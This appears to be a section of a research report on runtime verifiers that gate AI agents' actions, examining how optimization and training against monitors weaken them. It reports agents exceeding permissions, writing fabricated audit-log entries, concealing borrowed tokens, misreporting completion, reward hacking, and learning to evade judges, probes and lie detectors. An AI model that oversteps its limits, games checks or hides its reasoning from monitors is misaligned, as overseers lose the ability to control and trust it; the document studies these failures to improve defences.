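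These incidents are poor evidence of how often agents evade a runtime check in ordinary use, because the models were working on security tasks without their normal safeguards. But they show why a verifier should be cautious about an agent's account of its surroundings, since an agent that has convinced itself that a real system is only a simulation will describe an attack on it as harmless.

### Overeagerness or deception

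Much of the evidence supports the objection that most of these cases are overeager problem-solving and that "evasion" makes them sound more sinister than they are. The agents in AmPermBench edited files when they couldn't find a command, and those in the restricted environments mostly looked for permitted workarounds. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to agents trying to help.

If overeagerness explains a case, the agent should be open about what it did. The agent that sent seven forbidden requests was open about them, but the three runs in which the agent left out a borrowed token are harder to classify. Another hard case comes from AmPermBench, where the classifier stopped a few attempts to write fabricated entries in audit logs, which record who did what. The agent may have been imitating the record that the missing command would have produced, but a false entry could also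 mislead anyone investigating the deletion.

An agent can make a wrong report without meaning to deceive. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex reported a task complete in 11 of 36 steps in which it had passed fewer than half of the researcher's hidden tests. It had applied a rule from the project's instructions more strictly than the researcher intended, and its own tests had passed, so it had some reason to believe its reports.

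*Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides the strongest evidence against a purely innocent explanation. It catalogues cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and for deception, which includes steps to avoid detection or conceal an action. Of its 44 incidents, 25 (57%) involve both, which shows that some agents conceal their overreach. That percentage can't be applied to violations in general, because the catalogue leaves out honest misunderstandings. Its incidents also need not involve a runtime verifier.

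Overeagerness therefore seems the better default explanation when an ordinary coding agent exceeds its permission, but it isn't safe to assume in every case. A colleague whose branch was deleted has lost it either way, but the explanation matters for deciding what to change. An agent that misunderstood its limits may need only a clearer instruction, whereas one that was trying to get the check's approval could respond to the same instruction by finding another way to get it. Training can also teach an agent to choose actions that pass the check, even if the agent has no explicit plan to deceive.

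AmPermBench could provide a more direct test, because Ji and colleagues ran the same agent on the same prompts with and without permission checks. For the runs without checks, they report only how many tasks the agent completed safely, not how often it edited files instead of running commands. If the share of file edits was about the same in both conditions, the agent was probably not choosing them to avoid the classifier. A clearly higher share with the classifier on would suggest that the agent was adapting to the check.

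## Why a fixed verifier weakens under optimization

An agent can come to rely on a verifier's mistakes without planning to. This can happen whenever a process discards blocked actions and keeps the most useful of the rest. For example, the agent might retry after each denial, a program might generate many plans and pick one, or developers might train the agent with rewards for completed tasks. Optimization pressure is how strongly such a process favours actions that pass. A fixed verifier stays the same while the agent adapts to it.

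The argument that this pressure makes a fixed verifier less reliable has four premises:

1. The verifier only approximates the norm.
2. Some actions therefore pass even though they violate the norm.
3. Some of these violations serve the agent's objective better than any compliant action does.
4. The process that selects actions searches widely enough to find them.

If all four are true, accuracy measured on ordinary actions overstates accuracy on optimized ones.

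### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the user's old branches from a shared server, but the agent's objective counts every old branch removed, whoever owns it. The values and frequencies below are invented.

| Proposed action | Task value | True status | Verdict | Share of ordinary proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the old branches and ask which to delete | 2 | Compliant | Allow | 40% |
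| Delete the user's own old branches | 6 | Compliant | Allow | 50% |
| Delete everyone's old branches with the usual command | 9 | Violation | Block | 9% |
| Delete everyone's old branches by an unusual route | 8 | Violation | Allow | 1% |

On ordinary proposals this verifier is right 99% of the time. It never blocks legitimate work, and it stops nine violations in ten.

Now let the agent draw up *n* independent proposals and submit them in order of task value until one passes. The usual command always fails, so the unusual route wins whenever it is among the proposals. The chance of that is

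1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 1% for a single proposal, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. The verifier's verdict on each action never changes, unlike in the earlier retry calculation, where verdicts varied by chance. Violations become more common among the actions that run because the agent now finds and prefers an action it used to propose only rarely.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cannot observe how well a state *s* meets the true goal *G*(*s*), so it permits every state whose proxy score *M*(*s*) is at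 least *c*. A gate fits this model closely if its verifier scores each action and allows those above a threshold.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Selecting for a high score then also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the shortfall for a normally distributed goal *X* and independent normal error *Z*, which can be written for averages of zero as

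E[*X* | score] = score × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

If the error has a third of the goal's variance, an action that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1.5. The expected true value still rises with the score, so this mechanism alone makes the gains from optimization smaller than the gains in score, but it doesn't make optimization harmful.

Optimizing against a proxy can be harmful because of extremal Goodhart. The proxy may match the goal in familiar cases but fail in unusual ones, as a wind gauge does above its design limit. A verifier tested on commands that agents ordinarily write may similarly fail on commands found through thousands of attempts. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate than random error because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

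Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a sign of the goal without affecting the goal itself, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Approved deletions often come with a ticket in the company's tracking system, so a verifier might learn to treat a ticket as a sign of approval. If the agent opens the ticket itself, the verifier could then allow a deletion that nobody approved.

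In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. An agent that chooses actions because it knows how the verifier will classify them would be another example. The other Goodhart mechanisms don't require this knowledge, so a verifier can weaken even when the agent doesn't know it exists.

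*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes this classification, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional error may not be what Goodhart meant. For judging a gate, it may be more useful to distinguish errors by how much damage they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Long-tailed gaps favour the strong form. The damage from a wrongly approved command ranges from a stray file to the loss of a company's database, so long tails seem plausible for agents with wide access.

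### Nearest unblocked strategy

Designers often respond to a bad action by forbidding it, but the agent may then switch to a similar action that is still allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, named this the "nearest unblocked strategy". In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an agent judges *X* to be the best action, and its designers add a penalty *P* that they think covers everything like *X*. The next-best action may then be *X*′, the closest thing to *X* that does not trigger *P*. In the worked example, *X* is deleting everyone's branches with the usual command, and *X*′ is deleting them by the unusual route. The agent loses only one point by switching because the two actions have nearly the same effect.

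*Nearest unblocked strategy* lists the conditions under which this should recur after every new penalty. The agent must select actions for their consequences, or run a search that works similarly. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of *X*. The agent must also lack a complete definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses is too simple, since a designer can check every square. Chess is rich enough, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it doesn't need endless patches. A company's servers probably meet the conditions, because many commands can destroy the same data and no exact definition separates the deletions the user wanted from the rest.

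The essay reports no experiments. It supports its argument with hypothetical cases and a comparison with law, where people barred from one profitable practice often adopt the closest one that obeys the letter of the rule. The agents in AmPermBench that edited a file when they could not find the delete command made a similar substitution, but they were responding to a missing command rather than a verifier's verdict.

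Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should take only approved kinds of action, rather than anything that nobody has forbidden. A gate built this way allows only listed actions. It blocks unforeseen variants of a bad action, but it also blocks every legitimate action that the list's writers forgot.

### What it costs to change a rejected action

A rejected agent won't necessarily make the smallest change that gets its action past the verifier, since that change may be slow or spoil the result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this choice as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier that labels each input +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The other, Contestant, sees the classifier and may change an input *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, who therefore makes the lowest-cost change that wins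 acceptance if its cost is below 2, and otherwise leaves the input alone. In the paper's example, a school uses the number of books in a pupil's home to predict success, and parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

When an agent changes its action, it loses task value and may use extra time and computing. In the worked example, these losses total one point for switching from the blocked command to the unusual route, and three for switching to the user's own branches. The agent therefore takes the unusual route, which is still a violation. If that route lost the agent more than three points, the agent would comply even though the verifier still could not recognise the violation.

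How well Jury can prepare for this depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for "separable" costs, such as the price of extra books, where each state has its own cost however the contestant reached it. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding a locally optimal classifier, one that no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, and the problem can be easier in practice. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, a classifier designed to account for gaming beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the researchers had only a rough estimate of the spammers' costs.

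Keeping the classifier secret gives limited protection, because outsiders can often learn how it works from its decisions. An agent subject to a runtime check receives a decision every time it proposes an action.

Hardt and colleagues score Jury on the contestant's original input, so admitting a pupil who became a better student in order to get in can count as an error. The later paper *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a response improvement if it improves the quality the classifier is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. By these definitions, repairing a blocked action is improvement and working around the block is gaming.

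*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) works out when a decision rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it. Designing such a rule requires knowing what causes the quality being judged, as *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes, citing earlier research. A verifier that asks for a user's confirmation rewards an agent for getting authorization, because the confirmation creates the authorization, while a ticket may only accompany it.

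Some costs defeat every possible classifier. Let *c*⁺ be the unit cost of improvement and *c*⁻ the unit cost of gaming. In a single round, nobody chooses improvement if *c*⁺ > *c*⁻. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that over repeated rounds the condition becomes

(1 − βγ) *c*⁺ > *c*⁻,

where β and γ are both below 1 and together reflect how far ahead people plan and how well an improvement lasts. With *c*⁺ = 3 and *c*⁻ = 1, no single-round classifier can induce improvement. If βγ is 0.8, the effective cost of improvement falls to 0.6, and a good classifier can induce it. An agent that asks permission for one deletion usually gains nothing towards the next, so the single-round condition seems closer to what happens at a gate.

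*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) adds that people just short of the threshold prefer easy manipulation with an uncertain result to improvement that is certain but takes more effort. If agents behave similarly, workarounds should be most common for actions that the verifier almost allows. All these models assume rational players who know the rule and how much effort each option takes, which may be only loosely true of a language model.

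### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization against an imperfect judge increases. Their judges were reward models, which are trained on comparisons between answers to score a language model's output. Human judgement is expensive to collect, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's output.

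They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. For both, the researchers measured how far the optimized distribution of answers π had moved from the starting distribution π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and its square root *d*:

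KL = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)), *d* = √KL

For best-of-*n* selection, KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing from 100 answers gives a KL of 3.6 and a *d* of 1.9. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

A larger α means a larger early gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Setting the derivative to zero shows where true quality peaks. Under best-of-*n* selection, it peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gains are gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains are gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality under best-of-*n* selection peaks at about 147 answers. Choosing from more would raise the proxy score but lower true quality.

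Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also reduced the decline. The size of the optimized model mattered less than one might expect, since a model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

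The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect adversarial behaviour, because their models were too weak for it, and they warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models are capable enough. They used models from the GPT-3 series, and the agents that gates now check are far more capable.

The curves also describe graded scores, while a gate gives a yes-or-no verdict. An optimizer can keep raising a reward model's score, but once an action passes a gate, making it more acceptable to the verifier brings no further gain. The pressure towards violations comes from the task value instead. In the worked example, the share of violations rises towards 100% and levels off, and the shape of that curve depends on how common exploitable actions are. There is no reason to expect the same formula to hold for a gate. The curves would be more relevant if developers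 trained an agent to raise the verifier's confidence score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline even in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the decline is less certain than its existence.

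Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. In a simplified model where the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the best achievable gain over the starting model grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond the point where *K* matches log *M*, further optimization brings no more benefit and may do harm. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The logarithm makes progress expensive. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log *M* and raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. If verifiers behave similarly, which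 nobody has shown, collecting more labelled verdicts would be a slow way to keep up with a strongly optimized agent.

### When the argument fails

An agent's search may be too weak to find the verifier's mistakes. In the worked example, an agent that makes a single proposal finds the gap 1% of the time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) generalizes this point. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In the paper's example, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid would struggle even to get a change accepted if it acted at random. Limiting capability by the right amount can avoid the catastrophe and still produce useful results. Weak search is a strong objection for agents that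 take their first reasonable idea, but it becomes a weaker one as agents become more capable or developers train them for longer.

A violation may also score lower than a compliant action. Suppose the agent's objective counted only the user's own branches, and the unusual route was worth 5 points because it took longer. The agent would then choose the violation only if its proposals left out the compliant deletion worth 6. Its chance of choosing the violation would be 1% with one proposal and about 0.02% with ten, so more optimization would make the agent safer. In much ordinary coding work, the permitted method is probably also the easiest, so many of a verifier's blind spots would be harmless. The danger is greatest when the task measure rewards something the user did not ask for, or when compliance means waiting for a person.

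The verifier can improve along with the agent. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning when developers retrain the reward model *k* times over a total distance *d*. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*, so going from one round to four brings the same gain as going from four to sixteen. Retraining does not reduce the errors included in α, such as random noise. In Apollo's tests of auto mode, Anthropic's changes also helped against attacks Anthropic had not seen, which is encouraging. But each improved verifier stays fixed until the next update, and an agent can adapt to it in the meantime.

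Hard limits prevent some violations regardless of the verifier's verdict. If the server lets the agent's account delete only the user's own branches, neither of the violations in the table can succeed. However long the agent searches, the worst it can do is delete the wrong branches among the user's own. Hard limits are the most dependable of the four answers when the norm matches a technical boundary. They help less when the user wants some of those branches kept and has said so only in conversation.

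### Quantilizers: limiting how hard an agent optimizes

Another response is to limit the selection itself. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a "quantilizer", summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It starts from a base distribution γ of ordinary actions, such as those a person would probably take, ranks them by expected usefulness, and picks at random from the top share *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, whereas a maximizer always picks the best action.

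This cannot make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. If costs are never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of γ.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies that meet this bound.

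In the worked example, the unusual route makes up about 1.1% of the ordinary proposals that pass the gate. A maximizer with enough proposals chooses it almost every time. A 0.1-quantilizer over the passing actions chooses it about 11% of the time, and a 0.5-quantilizer about 2.2% of the time. Both quantilizers usually delete the user's own branches, as the user wanted.

Capping the number of independent proposals works in much the same way. Ten draws from γ can make an action at most ten times as likely to run, which is why the violation rate for ten proposals was just under 10%. The cap does not give the same guarantee for retries, because an agent that learns from each denial is no longer drawing from γ.

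The guarantee depends on γ being safe. If 5% of ordinary actions are violations, a 0.1-quantilizer could commit a violation half the time. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which matters for agents that take hundreds of actions. If an agent applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each step, a particular three-step plan can become 1,000 times as likely as under γ, and over a long session the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a distribution over plans. Training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation.

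### What the impossibility results imply for gates

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an outside filter cannot always make a language model safe. Their main theorem, which concerns filters that screen prompts, shows that some possible models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell apart from innocent ones.

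The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that nobody can read it without a set amount of computation. In the version they use, the reader must calculate

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

by squaring a number *t* times, one step after another. Whoever made the puzzle knows the prime factors of *n* and can take a shortcut. A powerful model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction, while a faster filter cannot even detect that there is one. Other theorems cover filters that rewrite prompts, and cases in which the model and a malicious user share a key.

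An action gate is closer to a filter on a model's outputs. Ball and colleagues show that for every model there is a second model, and a particular definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can separate the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter uses more computing power than the model. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this definition of harm at run time.

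The theorems prove that such models and definitions of harm can exist, but not that any deployed agent resembles them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, and they note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A transfer above a spending limit is easy to recognise, and cryptography cannot disguise the amount from the program that carries out the payment. The theorems therefore do not show how often a particular gate will miss a violation.

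No efficient verifier that works only from the outside can stop every harmful action of every possible agent while letting ordinary work through. Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. That claim is stronger than what matters for most gates, since a developer can still gain a great deal from a separate verifier that catches most violations by the agents people use.

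A gate can also avoid the conditions of the proof by accepting a narrower range of outputs. The construction hides a message in the many small choices a model makes as it writes, so it needs outputs that can vary a lot. A payment gate that accepts only a listed recipient and a capped amount allows very little variation. Arbitrary programs can vary a great deal, so if a gate has to approve them, the theorems are a good reason to distrust any claim that a small outside verifier will catch every harmful one.

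## Training agents against the verifier's verdict

Developers can use a verifier's verdicts to train an agent as well as to block its actions. If the agent learns not to attempt violations, the gate has fewer actions to block, and the agent also behaves better where there is no gate. But training may also teach the agent which violations the verifier misses, and a gate running the same verifier would miss them too.

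### Three uses of a verdict

A verifier used only at run time leaves the agent's weights unchanged. TRIAD, for example, trained the verifier but not the agent. An agent in this setup can learn within a session which actions fail, but it starts the next session without that knowledge unless developers train it on the transcripts.

Verdicts can also serve as rewards or penalties in reinforcement learning. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes such training for agents that use tools, with automated evaluators scoring each whole run. If a flag from the verifier lowers the score, the agent can avoid the penalty by following the norm or by violating it in a way the verifier misses. What the agent learns depends on which behavior it finds during training and what other rewards each brings.

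The last way to use the verdict is to filter training data. The developer discards the runs that the verifier flags and trains the agent to imitate the others. These include every violation the verifier missed, so the agent learns to treat those violations as good work. In the previous section's branch-deletion example, about 1.1% of the runs kept would be violations, and the share would be higher if the developer kept only the most valuable runs.

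A verifier can influence training even if developers don't use its verdicts as a score. If they reward only completed tasks but the verifier can block actions during training, a blocked action earns no reward, so training favours actions that the verifier allows. This is one way to produce the pressure on approval boundaries that Trębacz and colleagues describe.

The branch example can show how strong this effect might be. Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward as the agent moves away from its starting behaviour π₀, measured by the KL divergence and multiplied by a coefficient β. The behaviour that maximizes this total is

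π*(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) · exp(*R*(*a*) / β).

The table applies this formula to the proposals in the branch example. Each proposal's reward is its task value, except that the command the gate blocks gets a reward of zero.

| β | Share of proposals that use the unusual route after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

The reward in this calculation doesn't include the verifier's verdict. Without the gate, weakly restrained training would have favoured the usual command, which is worth 9, so the gate has replaced a violation it could detect with one it can't. The numbers are invented, and the experiments below don't test this indirect effect, because they all use a monitor's verdicts directly in training.

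### Penalizing flagged reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early warning about training against a monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could score well by cheating the tests instead of writing working code, which is known as reward hacking. A second language model read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and the agent lost reward when this reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. According to Cundy and Gleave in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the monitor was part of the training loop, and the researchers kept the true labels for evaluation.

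The penalty made the agent behave better under light optimization. With more optimization, the agent stopped writing down its plans but still cheated at a significant rate, so a developer watching only the monitor's alarms would have thought the problem was going away.

But the penalty applied to the agent's reasoning, whereas a gate judges proposed actions. An agent can easily hide a plan by leaving it out of its reasoning, without changing what it does. To get past an action verifier, it has to find a different action that looks acceptable and still earns the reward. Sometimes no such action exists, as when a gate enforces a spending limit. The result therefore doesn't show that agents will learn to evade action verifiers as easily.

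The argument against penalizing a model's reasoning is stronger. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may reveal information, such as an intention to misbehave, that training rewards the model for keeping out of its outputs. If developers also penalize the reasoning, they reward the model for leaving that information out of its reasoning too.

### Penalizing flagged outputs

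A closer test for gates is to hide the model's reasoning and penalize its output. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, without a chain of thought. The main task was to solve programming problems, but a loophole let the model replace the tests that graded its answer. Without a monitor, the model learned to use the loophole in all ten training runs.

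The researchers then penalized answers that a monitor flagged. One monitor was a larger language model acting as a judge, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being trained. They set each monitor to flag about 5% of legitimate answers. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Training with the judge left the model only slightly better at programming than before, and training with the probe left it slightly worse.

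To test whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping a fixed share at random. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. Unlike random mistakes, a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern that the model could learn.

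The rewards explain why this matters. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests. If a monitor that is right 90% of the time deducts 3 points for each alarm, cheating earns on average

0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time and triggers a false alarm 10% of the time, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work gets a higher average reward than cheating as long as the monitor keeps catching 90% of the cheating. If the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor catches only half the time, the average reward for cheating is 2.0.

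The model trained against the judge began adding reassuring material to its cheating answers. An explanation followed the code in 29% of cheating answers in runs with the judge, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. These explanations correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes (−0.03), so they can account for very little of its failure on their own.

The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first found ways of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Once cheating was common, the model's internal representations also shifted, so that the probe scored the same text lower. The model received only a numerical penalty and no information about how the probe worked. An evaluation at the end of training would have shown the shifted representations but not that the cheating came first.

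Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating. Heavy penalties stopped more of it, but they made the monitor such a large part of the reward that fooling it became worthwhile. With the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers.

These experiments used one model with 4 billion parameters, and the monitors judged written answers, not tool calls. But they show that a model can learn to evade a judge that sees only its output, which removes the main reason for thinking that Baker and colleagues' result applies only to reasoning.

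### When training produced honesty

Cundy and Gleave found that training against a detector worked under some conditions. They built about 65,000 examples in which someone asks an assistant about information it has been given. In one, a finance chief asks about rumoured problems with an app, and the assistant's notes mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. Each example has a truthful answer and a lie. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. This imitated a company whose cheaper reviewers prefer the lie unless the detector flags it.

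A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

At *t* = 0.7 this is −0.1, far below the value of the truth, and lying has the higher average value only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. Yet Cundy and Gleave found that models lied more than 85% of the time when trained against detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies. They trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries several answers to each question and learns from the best. These models had learned which lies the detector would miss, so its average recall was a poor guide to the incentive to lie during training.

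Three changes made honest models more likely.

- **A better detector.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its answers.
- **A stronger pull towards the starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.
- **Less exploration.** Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The model never tries out its own answers during training, so it gets no feedback on which of its lies succeed. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy.

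It probably helped that the starting model had already been trained to be honest, since a pull towards a dishonest one would have the opposite effect. The detector also read the original model's activations, so the trained model could fool it only by changing the text. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the probe read the activations of the model being trained, so training could change the activations as well as the text. Developers who want to run a probe on a deployed agent with little extra compute would also have it read the trained model's own activations.

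The detector remained somewhat useful even when models learned to lie. One model trained against a weak detector lied in 93% of its answers, nearly all of which scored just low enough to pass. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

### Training an agent on a gate's decisions

The most direct evidence for training on a gate's verdicts comes from Yu's (2026) *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, a study of a tool-using agent running on Qwen3-8B. The agent did banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo, including the benchmark's planted attacks. The gate applied fixed rules that software had derived from a written security policy. Yu collected 2,351 of the agent's own runs and replayed them through the gate.

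Training on successful runs reduced the share of runs with a violation from 37.2% to 30.8%. Keeping only the successful runs that the gate approved reduced it to 28.8%. Filtering by the gate's approval made little further difference because most successful runs were already compliant.

Showing the agent what to avoid had a much larger effect. Yu paired compliant, successful runs with rejected runs on the same task, cut each rejected run off at the forbidden call, and trained the agent with DPO on 113 such pairs. For comparison, Yu trained other versions with the same preferred runs but chose the rejected runs differently. All results come from held-out tasks with the gate switched off.

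| Rejected runs used in training | Share of them with a violation | Runs with a violation after training | Successful attacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.2% | 12.4% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% |
| Runs that the gate would block | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

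The more violations the rejected runs contained, the fewer the agent committed afterwards, which suggests that it learned from the verdicts and not just from extra training. Violations also fell from 37.7% to 11.0% under a style of attack that was absent from training. They fell from 34.8% to 16.7% on a set of tasks that Yu had left out of training, along with the rules for those tasks.

Yu counted violations with the same gate that supplied the training signal, so a lower count could mean either that the agent complies more often or that its violations now get past the gate. The attack figures help distinguish these explanations because the benchmark determines separately whether an attack succeeded. If the agent had merely learned to carry out the attacker's instructions in ways the gate missed, successful attacks would not have fallen to 0.5%. That measure covers only planted attacks,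 not other violations.

The agent also seems to have learned some of the gate's mistakes. On travel tasks that required it to change something, such as making a booking, its success rate fell from 64.3% to zero in the one training run for which Yu gives this breakdown. Some of the travel rules were stricter than the policy intended. Of the 71 successful runs that contained a call the gate would deny, 26 involved a change the user had requested. Training on false blocks can teach an agent not to attempt legitimate actions, which may explain part of the fall in the gate's intervention rate, from 39.2% of runs before training to 8.8% afterwards.

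Several features of the experiment probably made evasion unlikely. The agent learned from a small, fixed set of runs and could not experiment against the gate, much like the DPO models in Cundy and Gleave's study. The gate also tracked where information came from, so text in a tool's output could never count as the user's permission, and the agent could not satisfy this rule by describing its action differently. It is an open question whether the agent would still learn to comply under prolonged reinforcement learning, which would give it many more opportunities to find gaps.

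*AgentLTL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents with a verifier that checks the sequence of their tool calls against formal rules about what must happen and in what order. The reward combined the verifier's compliance score with answer correctness and the similarity of the calls to a known good sequence. On held-out problems, average compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770, and correctness rose from 0.296 to 0.728.

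*AgentLTL* argues that the joint rise rules out one simple form of gaming, in which an agent breaks no rules because it does almost nothing. This is convincing for empty or nearly empty runs, but it doesn't exclude subtler gaming, because correctness and similarity were also part of the reward. The known good sequences also make the setting easier than most deployments, where ambiguous requests, such as one to clean up old branches, won't all have a model answer.

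### Testing the remedies

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training and using it to check whether the model has adapted. In principle, training never rewards the agent for learning that monitor's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues tested this on three training runs in which the model had learned to evade a judge based on Qwen3 235B. They gave the same outputs to three judges that were not used in training.

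| Judge | Fall in accuracy over training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% |

The new judges lost nearly as much accuracy as the one the model had trained against. All four are language models and used the same instructions, so they probably share many weaknesses. Changing the model is therefore not enough to make an audit independent. An auditor could use a different kind of evidence, such as a person's review of a random sample or a record of which files changed. An audit also loses its value if developers keep adjusting the training until the agent passes, because they are then selecting the agent partly for passing the audit.

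Retraining the verifier on the agent's new behaviour can help, but perhaps only for a while. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model did not cheat and its representations did not shift. When they changed the order of the training data, the new probe still suppressed cheating, but the representations shifted as much as they had with the original probe. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed that shift. The experiment tested only one update of the verifier, whereas a company would need repeated updates over months of training.

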